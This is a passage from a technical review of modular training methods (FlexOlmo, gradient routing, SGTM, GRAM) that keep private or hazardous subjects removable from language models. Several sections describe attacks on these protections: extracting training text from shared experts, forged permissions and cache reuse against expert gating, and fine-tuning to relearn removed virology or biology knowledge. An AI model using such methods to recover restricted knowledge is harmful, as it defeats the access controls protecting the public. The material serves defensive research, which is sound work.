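Opting out satisfies noninterference exactly if the developer skips router tuning and fixes the settings in advance, because any change to the departed owner's data would then affect only the parts that the developer deletes.

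Router tuning breaks the guarantee, even though it uses only public text. Each owner trains a small classifier to tell their documents from public ones, then uses it to pick the public documents most like their own. The developer tunes all the router rows together, including the public one, on these proxy documents and other public text. Private data influences the tuning through the choice of documents, which is an implicit flow. It also does so through the experts, because the gradient for the math row depends on the news expert's predictions. In the earlier example, tuning beside the news expert might lower math's score from 2.6 to 2.4. Deleting the news expert would then leave math with 60 per cent instead of 65, so the news data would still affect the model after its expert was removed.

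Shi and colleagues do not measure this trace. Skipping the tuning avoids it and lowers the average score by only 1.1 points, while raising the math score from 48.5 to 52.1. A developer who wants the higher average could repeat the tuning for each permitted set of owners, leaving out the experts and proxy documents of owners outside the set. Each repetition would take about 5 billion tokens, and the number of possible sets doubles with each new owner.

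Shared settings are a smaller problem. Tests of the merged model showed that performance levelled off at four active experts, but a choice among eight possible numbers can carry at most three bits of information. It would be more serious if a developer removed from the public training text everything that also appears in an owner's files. The public model would then depend on those files through the missing text, and no later deletion could undo that dependence.

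### Switching experts for each request

Although opting out permanently means deleting files, serving users with different permissions requires switching experts on or off at every request. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, built and attacked a system that does this. They froze Qwen3-30B-A3B, an existing mixture-of-experts model, and added 16 private experts at each of two layers. The system uses a trusted permission, which the prompt can't alter, to set the scores of all forbidden experts to minus infinity before the router selects experts. If the permission is missing or malformed, the system treats the request as unauthorised.

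The system also labels its caches and does not reuse a cache under a different permission. A transformer caches intermediate results to avoid recomputing earlier text, and reusing results from an authorised request could let the private experts influence an unauthorised one.

No private expert ran in any of the 96 events where access was denied, which included forged roles, batches of mixed permissions and attempts to reuse caches. In contrast, parts of a LoRA behind a similar switch still ran 1,225 times when access was off, compared with 2.9 million times when it was on. Where access was allowed, the private experts' benefit ranged from 21.3 percentage points on one tool-use test to slightly below zero on another.

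Huang and Singh distinguish three easily confused claims: that a private module does not run, that training changed only that module, and that the module is useful. Noninterference requires the first two. If an expert were removed from FlexOlmo with a tuned router, a count of its runs would be zero, but its data would still affect the output through the other router rows. Huang and Singh also point out that even when the first two claims are established, the public model may have the same ability from its own training.

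### What an owner gives away by sharing an expert

When a data owner opts out, their expert is removed from the model and no longer affects its outputs. This gives no protection against someone who has the expert's weights, which owners share in order to contribute.

To test whether training text could be recovered, Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the math data, gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document, and sampled ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original. The rate was 0.7 per cent for FlexOlmo with the math expert, 1.6 per cent for an ordinary model trained on the same math data, and 0.1 per cent for a public model that had never seen it. The rate was 60 per cent for a deliberately overfitted model, which confirms the attack can work.

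Shi and colleagues consider these rates a probable upper bound because, they say, math is the smallest closed set and its expert went over its data most often. But their statistics list Reddit at half the size of math, so at 50 billion tokens per owner the Reddit expert would have repeated its data about five times, against two or three for math. The test also ran the merged model normally, whereas an attacker with the weights could send every token through one expert. For private or sensitive data, the paper advises owners to train with differential privacy before sharing, and each owner can decide separately whether to do so.

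The router row reveals something too. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026), in *MetaMoE*, object that FlexOlmo exposes the average embedding of the private data. This is somewhat overstated, because the average is only the row's starting point and training then moves it. Their own system starts each row from an average over N private documents and m public proxies, and they argue that nobody can recover the private average without knowing N. Rearranging their formula shows how little this hides:

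> private average = e + (m/N) × (e − proxy average)

Here e is the shared row, and an observer knows every term on the right-hand side except N. With the 500 proxies used in the paper and 10,000 private documents, the correction is only 5 per cent of the gap between e and the proxy average. A rough guess at N, or just using e, therefore gives nearly the right answer.

The list of chosen proxies can leak private information, because the algorithm ranks public documents with a classifier trained on the private data. If a drug company's 500 proxies are all about one rare disease, the list reveals what the company is working on. Jiang and colleagues also state that the list carries no private information because every document on it is public, but the two-line program discussed earlier assigned only public constants and still leaked a secret bit.

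MetaMoE scores 81.6 per cent on three common-sense tests with an eight-billion-weight Llama model, compared with 77.5 per cent for FlexOlmo. Its last step tunes the router and all the experts together on everyone's proxies, so deleting an expert afterwards would leave traces of it in the other experts and the router. *DistMoE* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, is closer to FlexOlmo. It trains each private expert beside a public one and then calibrates the routing, so the merged router needs no training on the combined private data.

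### Layers that every domain trains

FlexOlmo's guarantee depends on freezing the attention layers, which an earlier design didn't do. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave a language model one MLP expert for each of eight domains, such as court opinions and medical papers, and used each training document's label to choose the expert. They trained the attention layers and the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) on all the domains, so they warn that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten that expert's domain.

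Removing a domain's expert undid most of its benefit but not all of it, compared with retraining from scratch without the domain. Average perplexity on a domain's own text was 18.2 with its expert, 28.5 with the expert removed, and 30.6 for a model that had never seen the domain. The gap between the last two was larger on news sentences, at 25.5 and 30.4. On two broad collections of web text and news, removal gave worse perplexity than never having seen the data. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how much it depends on particular data, so this doesn't show that removal eliminated the data's influence more completely than retraining without it.

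DEMix can also add an expert later while keeping the rest of the model frozen, as FlexOlmo does for every owner. Deleting such an expert restores the previous model exactly. But the new expert starts as a copy of the most similar existing one. An expert for COVID-19 papers, for example, started as a copy of the medical expert, so if the medical publisher later withdrew its data, the developer would have to delete both experts.

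Recent work suggests that keeping shared layers frozen is harder once a model must learn new behaviour as well as new knowledge. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained experts for math, code, tool use and safety, in stages that included instruction training and reinforcement learning. With the shared layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use, close to the untrained model's score. Unfreezing the embeddings and the output layer raised this to 46.4. The reinforcement-learning stage for math made no progress until the attention layers could change too.

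Morrison and colleagues therefore average the changed shared layers across experts and train the router on a 5 per cent sample of every domain's instruction data. The resulting model scored 49.1 overall, against 50.5 for full retraining. The method works well for their aim of upgrading one skill without retraining the rest. It would fail as an opt-out, because a deleted expert's data would still influence the averaged layers and the router. Merging FlexOlmo's experts and then training the whole model to follow instructions would create the same problem.

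### Sharing a part under differential privacy

*NoEsis* (Romijnders, Laskaridis et al., 2025) allows some influence between domains and bounds it. Its model completes code in three domains: Python, Java and Go. The first training stage uses documents from all three to learn 32 shared prompt vectors, which the model processes before every input. This stage clips each document's gradient and adds noise, which gives differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The bound is the one given earlier for datasets that differ by one document, with δ added to the right-hand side to allow for rare failures. The second stage trains a separate LoRA adapter on each domain's documents, without noise. Python documents can affect the finished Go model only through the shared vectors, so the bound also covers each Python document's influence on that model.

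Accuracy was higher than in a version with no shared part, by 0.8 percentage points on Python, 1.0 on Java and 2.4 on Go, which had only 2,000 training documents compared with Python's 100,000. Romijnders and colleagues also tested whether someone using one domain's model could tell which documents had been used to train another domain's model. When they used the Go model to identify Java training documents, they scored 65.4 per cent with ordinary sharing and 55.7 per cent with the private version; guessing would score 50 per cent.

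The bound protects single documents. As with the subreddits, it guarantees almost nothing for a whole domain, since even Go's 2,000 documents raise ε to 2,000. A domain also cannot withdraw by having the shared vectors deleted. Without them, Python accuracy fell from 69.1 to 4.7 per cent, because the adapters had learned to rely on them. Training also requires a trusted server that receives every domain's data, which the owners FlexOlmo was designed for could not provide.

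## Gradient routing: choosing which weights each example may change

The designs above require a domain label for each document. Developers who want to keep a subject such as weapons biology out of a model seldom have labels that good, because the relevant text is scattered across pages on medicine, farming and chemistry. They usually rely on data filtering instead, using a classifier to flag documents on the subject and removing them before training. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did this for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 per cent, measured relative to random guessing, while the model kept its beneficial capabilities.

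Filtering satisfies noninterference for the removed documents, because they never change a weight. It gives no protection against documents the classifier misses, and catching more of them means discarding more useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that finds 98 per cent of hazardous biology documents, but only 44 per cent of what it flags is hazardous, and it removes more than 8 per cent of the training data.

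In gradient routing, the developer trains a single network on all the data, including the flagged documents, but lets each example change only chosen weights. Examples whose effect should be removable, called forget data, update a small region of the network, and examples whose effect should stay, called retain data, update the rest. After training, the developer deletes the small region, a step called ablation.

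### Masks on the backward pass

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method as a change to backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients by working backwards from the loss. Suppose the network computes a number v and then uses it to compute several others, each called u. In ordinary backpropagation, the slope of the loss at v is the sum, over all the u's, of the slope at u times the rate at which u changes with v. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a mask weight α, which the developer can set separately for every example and every connection:

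> routed slope at v = Σᵤ α(v → u) × (routed slope at u) × ∂u/∂v

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the update along that connection, and a negative α reverses it, so training on the example pushes the weights behind the connection towards a worse prediction. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, doesn't change.

Gradient routing takes one extra line of code per layer. The line uses a stop-gradient operator, which passes a value on unchanged but makes the training program treat it as a constant. If a layer outputs h and the mask is m, the program replaces h with m × h + (1 − m) × stop(h). The two terms add up to h, but the gradient passes only through the first, so it is multiplied by m. With h = 4 and m = 0.25, the sum is 1 + 3 = 4 and the gradient is a quarter of its usual size.

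Gradient routing therefore lets the whole network process a document that is allowed to change only a small part of its weights. In the expert designs, by contrast, a document that trains one expert doesn't run through the other domains' experts.

### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

The first demonstration used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. Cloud and colleagues compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the top half of the code and 5 to 9 to the bottom half. To test the split, they trained new decoders that each received only one half of the code, without letting this training change the code. If a new decoder can't reconstruct a 3 from the bottom half, that half probably holds little information about 3s.

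The table gives the average error per pixel when a decoder works from the bottom half alone.

| Training of the autoencoder | Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, with penalties on the code | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Neither, trained on 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Routing produced the intended split only when combined with a penalty on the size of the numbers in the code. The penalty pushes the network to leave unneeded entries at zero. Cloud and colleagues call separating digits this way "unnatural", since different digits share many strokes.

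The autoencoder in the last row was trained without images of the digits 0 to 4, so it satisfies noninterference exactly for those images. Yet a decoder can reconstruct them from the autoencoder's code as well as it can images of other digits. Removing a subject's data therefore doesn't always remove the model's ability to represent that subject. Gradient routing targets the ability, so its results need a separate check against noninterference.

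### Expand, Route, Ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it on a transformer with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. The forget data was the 20 per cent of stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added 64 neurons to the MLP in each of the first five layers, trained the model on all the stories with routing, and then deleted the added neurons. A few steps of training on 64 stories outside the forget data repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

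Each token had its own mask. A token that appears only in forget stories, such as "tree", got the strongest mask, while "bird" got a weaker one and "the" almost none. The strongest mask had a weight of −0.75 on the original neurons, so forget text changed the weights that were kept, in the direction that made them worse at predicting that text. This may help remove an ability, but it violates noninterference from the start, because a model that has learned to avoid particular words depends on the text containing them.

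Cloud and colleagues varied the share of forget stories that were labelled and treated the unlabelled ones as retain data. When any labels were missing, their method raised the loss on forget stories more than filtering did. When all the labels were present, filtering was the most resistant to retraining on 64 forget stories. They also tested representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a finished model so that its internal vectors for forget text move towards a random vector, while those for retain text stay where they were. RMU gave the highest forget loss at first, but retraining undid most of the effect.

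The method also made the model worse. In one sample about a kind girl named Lily, the ablated model wrote that she "saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, routed 20 virology tokens to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. After ablation, repair and retraining on virology text, the loss was 0.182 above its original value on virology and 0.032 above it on ordinary web text. This comparison is limited evidence of resistance to an attacker with more material, because the virology retraining used only two examples for 20 steps, while the repair used 32 batches of 128 passages of web text. The paper also applies routing to reinforcement learning, to confine an unwanted behaviour to one module.

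### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues' version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every block for forget data. It sorts the training data into three groups because a classifier can label only some documents with high confidence.

| Data | Forward pass | Weights that the example may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Whole network | Forget weights |
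| Labelled retain | Forget weights set to zero | Retain weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

Setting the forget weights to zero on labelled retain data trains the rest of the network to work without them, so ablating them does less damage.

SGTM masks the gradients of weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of neuron outputs. Masking a neuron's output gradient blocks updates to the weights that compute the output, but not to the weights that multiply it in the next layer. The gradient of each of those later weights is the neuron's output times the gradient at the point the weight feeds into, and the mask changes neither. Forget data could therefore still change the second weight matrix in each MLP. The older method also stops gradients from passing back through the neuron to earlier layers, which distorts their training. SGTM computes all the gradients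 normally and then sets those of the retain weights to zero. In the Wikipedia test described below, the older method finished training with losses similar to those of a model trained on filtered data when that model was 20 per cent of the way through training.

### Absorption and interference in two weights

Cloud and colleagues suggest that gradient routing can also help with documents that the classifier missed, through an effect they call absorption. Labelled forget data creates useful features in the forget weights. When the model trains on an unlabelled document on the same subject, those features already help predict it, so the error is smaller and the other weights have less to learn. In one experiment, they routed only the token "California" to a single entry of the vectors that pass between layers. Afterwards, the tokens most closely associated with that entry also included "Oregon",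 "Texas" and "Sacramento".

A network with two weights shows how absorption works and its downside. Its prediction for an input x is (r + f)x, where r is a retain weight and f is a forget weight. The loss is half the squared error, the step size is 0.5, and both weights start at 0.

A labelled forget example comes first, with x = 1 and correct answer a. The mask holds r at 0, and f rises to 0.5a. An unlabelled example follows, with x = 1 and correct answer 1. The network now predicts 0.5a, so its error is 0.5a − 1, and the update gives:

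> r = 0 − 0.5 × (0.5a − 1) = 0.5 − 0.25a

The developer then deletes f. The remaining model predicts (0.5 − 0.25a)x, which still depends on the forget example, even though the mask correctly kept that example from updating r. Anyone who knows the unlabelled example and the training settings, and can read r, can compute the secret exactly as a = 2 − 4r. If the program had treated the second example as retain data, it would have set f to zero in the forward pass, and r would be 0.5 whatever a was.

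Now let a = 1, so the unlabelled example is identical to the forget example and the classifier should have labelled it. With f at 0.5, r rises only to 0.25, half of what it would reach without f. If five labelled copies come first, f reaches about 0.97 and the unlabelled copy raises r by less than 0.016, so absorption keeps almost all of that copy out of the retain weights.

Absorption works because f contributes to the prediction and so changes the update to r. This influence violates noninterference. A developer could instead switch off the forget weights for everything not labelled as forget data. The retain weights would then not depend on any labelled forget example, but they would learn in full from every forget document that was not labelled. Apart from the shared components discussed below, they would be exactly the same as if the developer had filtered the data, and routing would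 add only a detachable part for authorised users.

The better choice depends on how reliable the labels are. A company's restricted code can be labelled reliably from folder permissions, so there is little reason to accept the interference. For weapons biology, documents that the labelling misses are the greater danger, and the exact content of the labelled ones is probably not secret.

### How much of the missed data gets through

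Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missed data with a bilingual version of the children's stories. The English text was the retain data, and a machine translation into Spanish was the forget data. They trained a model with 64 million weights on 1.2 billion tokens and assigned one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each block to Spanish. They labelled a quarter of the English text as retain data, left the rest unlabelled, and mixed a varying share of the Spanish text into this unlabelled text.

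Their measure, which they call leakage, converts a loss into an amount of text. Let L(n) be the loss on Spanish of an ordinary model trained on all the English text plus n tokens of Spanish. Suppose that an SGTM model has seen u unlabelled Spanish tokens, and that its loss on Spanish after ablation is ℓ. Then:

> leakage = n / u, where n is the number for which L(n) = ℓ

They found n by training ordinary models with increasing amounts of Spanish and interpolating between the two nearest. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

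When 20 per cent of the Spanish data (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the ablated SGTM model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million weights, leaked more at every percentage tested, which suggests that the method improves with model size, though the tests covered only a narrow range of sizes.

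To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues compared the size of the gradients from Spanish and English text, relative to the size of the weights, with no masks applied. Spanish text gave the forget weights much larger updates than English text did, while the retain weights' updates differed only slightly in size between the two languages. The forget weights clearly specialise in Spanish, but the size of the updates alone can't explain why so little Spanish remains after ablation. Shilov and colleagues think the direction of the updates matters too.

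Low leakage shows that a model predicts the forget subject badly on average. A single password or name that survived from one document would hardly change the measurement. Leakage also doesn't capture influence that fails to improve predictions. In the two-weight network with a = 2, r ends at 0, further from 2 than it would have been without the forget example. A test based on the forget loss would not detect this influence, even though a can be recovered exactly from r.

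SGTM also did best against filtering when the classifier missed some of the Spanish. Its loss on Spanish was then higher than the filtered model's, and this advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40 and 80 per cent of the Spanish. The advantage disappeared when the classifier missed nothing. SGTM was usually worse at English, most clearly when the classifier was accurate. When the classifier missed 1 per cent of the Spanish, SGTM's English loss was about what the filtered model had reached four-fifths of the way through training.

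### What both kinds of data share

Unlike in the two-weight example, many weights in the bilingual test did not belong to just one side. Spanish has many tokens that rarely occur in English, so Shilov and colleagues let both languages update the embeddings and kept them after ablation. The embedding table has 50,257 rows of 512 numbers, or about 26 million of the model's 64 million weights. The configuration example in safety-research's *Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM)*, the code released with the paper, also leaves the embeddings unmasked. Labelled Spanish text could therefore directly change 40 per cent of the weights that the developer meant to keep or share, which may explain part of the measured leakage.

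In the Wikipedia test, the embeddings count as retain weights, so labelled forget data can't change them. But according to an appendix, both forget and retain data still change the weights of the normalisation layers, which rescale the vectors between steps. There are few of these weights, but they are enough to rule out a guarantee of noninterference.

The optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into updates, is another route by which forget documents can affect retain weights. Shilov and colleagues use AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares, and also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. A weight can therefore change even when its gradient is set to zero. Their settings for the two averages are 0.9 and 0.95, so if a retain weight has had a steady gradient for some time, a step with zero gradient still moves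 it 0.9/√0.95, or about 92 per cent, as far as usual. This drift depends on the number and timing of the forget documents but not on their content.

The usage example in the code sets the gradients to zero and then calls a single optimiser. According to *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, however, Shilov and colleagues used a separate AdamW optimiser for each set of weights. This stops forget data from affecting the retain weights through the optimiser, as long as the retain weights' optimiser takes no step on forget data. It doesn't help with shared embeddings, where a Spanish batch alters the averages that determine the next English update. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) faces a similar problem because it alternates ordinary training with steps that deliberately worsen a model's predictions on medical text. It keeps separate averages for the two kinds of step, so that each affects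 the other only through the weights.

Gradient clipping can also let forget data affect the retain weights. It scales down an update when the gradient is too long, and the usual version measures the length over all the weights together. Suppose the limit is 1 and the retain weights have a gradient of length 3. If no other weights have a gradient, clipping reduces it to length 1. If forget tokens in the same batch add a gradient of length 4 on the forget weights, the total length is 5, and clipping reduces the retain weights' gradient to length 0.6. Cloud and colleagues clipped gradients at 1.0 in their larger language models.

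### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues chose biology as a more realistic subject than Spanish, which is easy to tell from English. They trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled the biology articles, which held 3.7 per cent of the text. Each article got only one label, so articles on medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. The researchers labelled 10 per cent of the remaining text as retain data and left the rest unlabelled. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

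Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the paper converts each loss into the amount of training computation an ordinary model would need to reach it. The table shows this amount as a fraction of the full training run. A low figure for biology means the removal succeeded.

| | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Weak filter | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
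| Strict filter | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept far more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter. The general knowledge it lost was equivalent to losing 5 per cent of the training computation, or 6 per cent by another figure in the same paper. The filtered models score above 100 per cent because they were trained on more general articles in place of the biology. Repeating the experiment with military topics instead of biology gave similar results.

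These figures describe the model after ablation. An authorised user would use the complete model, which was poor at biology, matching an ordinary model after 15 per cent of the training. One attention head and 64 neurons per block, with everything else masked, evidently could not learn the subject well. Another version had 256 neurons and let biology text update the embeddings and the second table of each MLP. The extra sharing raised the complete model to 70 per cent on biology, but it also left more biology available to other users after ablation, at 12 per cent.

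### Relearning the removed subject

A high loss on biology could mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it no longer expresses it. To tell these apart, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on all the data. The RMU model needed 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model needed 325 steps, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models each needed 350, or 92 million biology tokens.

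This is good evidence that SGTM does more than hide the knowledge. Part of the resistance could come from SGTM's slightly worse general knowledge, so the test was repeated with filtered models whose training was stopped early, at the same general loss as SGTM. SGTM then needed about as many steps as the weak filter. Its biology loss fell faster at the start, which is interpreted in the paper as a sign that it had lost some of the knowledge only superficially.

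Matching a filtered model may not be enough against a determined attacker. Glarou and Jaggi trained models with up to a billion weights and counted how many tokens of medical papers each then had to be trained on to match an unfiltered model on such text. At the largest size, a filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens, and applying RMU to it raised this to 150,000. Their own method, which filters the data and also trains against some of the removed documents, raised it to 2.1 million. This made the model harder to misuse but moved it further from noninterference, because the forbidden documents directly shaped its surviving weights.

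### Limits of the evidence

Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. Their largest model is far smaller than current systems, although *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extends a related design to 5 billion weights. Spanish and Wikipedia biology stand in for dangerous knowledge, and a subject that makes up nearly 4 per cent of the training text is probably much more common than a real hazard would be. The models were also too small to test meaningfully for dangerous capabilities, so all the results are measurements of loss. Cloud and colleagues report that routing is sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask weights, which makes it hard to balance removal against general quality.

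Ablation also does not stop anyone from supplying the removed knowledge in the prompt. Models trained on filtered data have the same weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share it.

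## GRAM: modules that switch knowledge on and off

SGTM gives a developer one removable region for one subject. To open virology to a vaccine laboratory and cybersecurity to a security firm, the developer needs a separate switch for each. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues built a model with such switches and described it in July 2026 in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), adds one small MLP per restricted subject beside the ordinary MLP in every block of a transformer. The ordinary MLPs, the attention layers, the embeddings and all other shared weights form the core. Each block adds up the outputs of the parts that are switched on:

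> output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Each switch m is 0 or 1. During training, the batch's label sets the switches. When the model is in use, the developer sets them to match the user's permissions, and setting a switch to 0 has the same effect as deleting its module. GRAM has no learned router, so unlike an ordinary mixture of experts, it doesn't leak information through the choice of experts.

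### How often restricted text changes the core

A batch of restricted text runs through the core and its own module. It always updates the module, and it also updates the core with a probability that the developer chooses. This probability is one of three settings.

| Setting | What it controls | Stories | Dual-use text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary factor | How often a restricted subject's batches come up, relative to its share of the data | 1 | 3 (4 for code) |
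| Auxiliary spread | Chance that a restricted batch also updates the core | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Core robustness | Chance that a general batch also runs through one random module and updates it | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An auxiliary spread above zero lets restricted text leak into the general weights at a chosen rate. In the main experiments, the general weights were frozen for 70 per cent of the restricted batches of stories and only half of the dual-use batches, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for a wider public, describes them as temporarily frozen whenever the model learns from restricted text. With an auxiliary factor of 3, each virology document comes up about three times. If each appearance has an independent one-half chance of changing the general weights, about seven documents in eight change them at least once. Deleting the virology module therefore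 leaves much of the virology text's influence in place.

Core robustness opens a second path. When a general batch runs through the virology module, the module's output affects the update to the core, as the forget weight affected the retain weight in the two-weight network. Roland and colleagues allow this for a practical reason. In a version trained on stories without core robustness, the core scored 0.98 on general text with every module off but 0.87 with one module on, because the modules had never run on general text during training. When a module ran on every general batch, the core came to rely on the modules, and its score without them fell to 0.79.

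A third path is gradient accumulation, where the training program splits a large batch into small ones, adds up their gradients and makes a single update. If small batches with different labels share one running total, gradients from restricted text can end up in the core's update. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* calls leakage in this direction "largely benign", since the auxiliary spread already lets restricted text into the core. But it would break the guarantee for a developer who had set the spread to zero. Running each part that should not learn from a small batch on a detached copy of its weights prevents the leak, because the copy gives the same output but collects no gradient.

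The core would learn from general text alone if GRAM adopted this remedy, kept its separate optimisers, and set both the spread and the core robustness to zero. No experiment tested that combination.

### Compute Ratio and the story experiments

The scores above are Compute Ratios, a more exact version of the measure used in SGTM's Wikipedia test. The researchers first train an ordinary baseline model of the same size on all the data. For each subject, they record its loss about 100 times during training and fit a curve that gives the loss L after s training steps:

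> L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

Reading the curve backwards gives L⁻¹(ℓ), the number of steps at which the baseline reached a loss ℓ. The score of another model on that subject is then:

> Compute Ratio = L⁻¹(the model's loss) / L⁻¹(the baseline's final loss)

A model with its virology module off has a Compute Ratio of 0.6 on virology if it predicts virology as well as the baseline did after 6,000 of its 10,000 training steps. A ratio above 1 means the model did better than the baseline. Small differences in loss can produce large differences in the ratio. With α = 0.1 and s₀ close to zero, a loss 5 per cent above the baseline's gives a ratio of 0.61.

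The first experiment used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million weights. Four restricted topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had a module, and the other 44 formed the general data. For comparison, the researchers trained five models on filtered data, one on the general stories alone and four on the general stories plus one restricted topic each. They also tested MaxEnt, which further trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible in its predictions on the topic being removed.

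| Compute Ratio | General topics | Topic switched on | Topics removed | Removed topics after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The attack fine-tuned each model on 128 passages from a removed topic. Before this fine-tuning, the filtered models already scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because most of what helps to predict a story about aliens is ordinary English. In one sample story, a boy called Samuel wakes to a whirring noise outside. GRAM continued it with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off. The separation also held when the number of restricted topics increased from 4 to 20, although the score on removed topics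 rose slightly.

GRAM's scores can be very close to those of filtering even when its core has learned from the restricted stories. As the auxiliary spread increased from 0 to 1, the score rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general topics, from 0.88 to 1.04 with a topic switched on, and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. At zero, the core did worse on the removed topics than a model that had never read about them, probably because it was weaker overall. At 0.3, it had learned enough from the restricted stories to match that model. When choosing the spread, the developer trades better general and switched-on performance against weaker removal, and one setting happens to match filtering.

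Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, developed a related design in which every document updates the shared weights, as with a spread of 1. They trained a billion-weight model on six million Wikipedia articles. Each article used 500 shared neurons per layer and 100 chosen at random for it from a pool of 8,000. When a fact appears in only one article, other articles keep disturbing what the shared neurons learn about it, so the article's selected neurons learn it first and leave the shared ones little to correct. Switching off the selected neurons removed most facts found only in that article and kept facts that other articles also contain, much like retraining without the article. The method is better suited to removing single facts than a whole subject, because many documents reinforce a subject. It is also far from noninterference, because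 about 75,000 articles use each neuron in the pool.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second experiment used a model with 800 million weights. The data consisted of 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and Lisp code, which stood in for a company's specialised code. Each subject's module had 49 million weights. The general papers went through the same conversion as the restricted ones so that the scores would reflect knowledge of a subject rather than familiarity with the layout of papers.

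Switching a module off lowered the score on its subject to about the level of a model trained without it, while performance on general text stayed near the baseline. Gradually increasing the virology module's switch value between 0 and 1 raised the virology score smoothly to 0.98 and left the general score flat. Removing a module mainly worsened predictions of specialised words, such as "fission" and "scission" in a sentence on nuclear physics.

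In the malicious fine-tuning test, the attacker had 512 passages from a removed subject, about half a million tokens, and could train on them up to 200 times. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while the attack undid most of MaxEnt's effect. The attacker was weak because it had only 1.3 per cent of the text that the module had learned from. In the SGTM test described earlier, recovering biology took tens of millions of tokens. The GRAM researchers expect an attacker with more text to recover part of a removed subject even from a filtered model.

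They then repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with training data that grew in proportion and restricted text held at 1 per cent of the general text. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the gap between virology, which was switched on, and the removed subjects widened, and the models recovered less under attack. Anthropic concludes that bypassing the protection became relatively harder with scale. Part of this trend comes from the test's design, because the attacker always had the same half a million tokens. That was more than a fifth of a subject's training text for the smallest model and 0.2 per cent for the largest. The larger models were also better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones.

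The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they accumulated gradients. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) later applied gradient routing to models of 8 and 32 billion weights, though it did so after pretraining. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models.

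### LoRA adapters on a filtered base

A simpler method gives a stronger guarantee. The developer trains a base model on the general text alone, freezes it, and then trains one LoRA adapter per restricted subject. The base was never trained on the labelled restricted text, so deleting the adapters leaves a model that is exactly independent of that text, provided the developer did not use it to choose the base's settings. The same argument supports the guarantee for Tiwari and colleagues' experts.

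In the 800-million-weight experiment, this method and GRAM scored about the same on general text, retained subjects, removed subjects and resistance to the attack. The adapters had as many weights as GRAM's modules, and both methods used the same amount of training computation. A smaller test swapped the modules, putting LoRA adapters in GRAM and small MLPs on the filtered base. The scores hardly changed, so any difference between the methods comes from how they train rather than the type of module. The researchers caution that a small amount of restricted text and a single pass over the data favour LoRA, which may lack the capacity to learn a larger subject.

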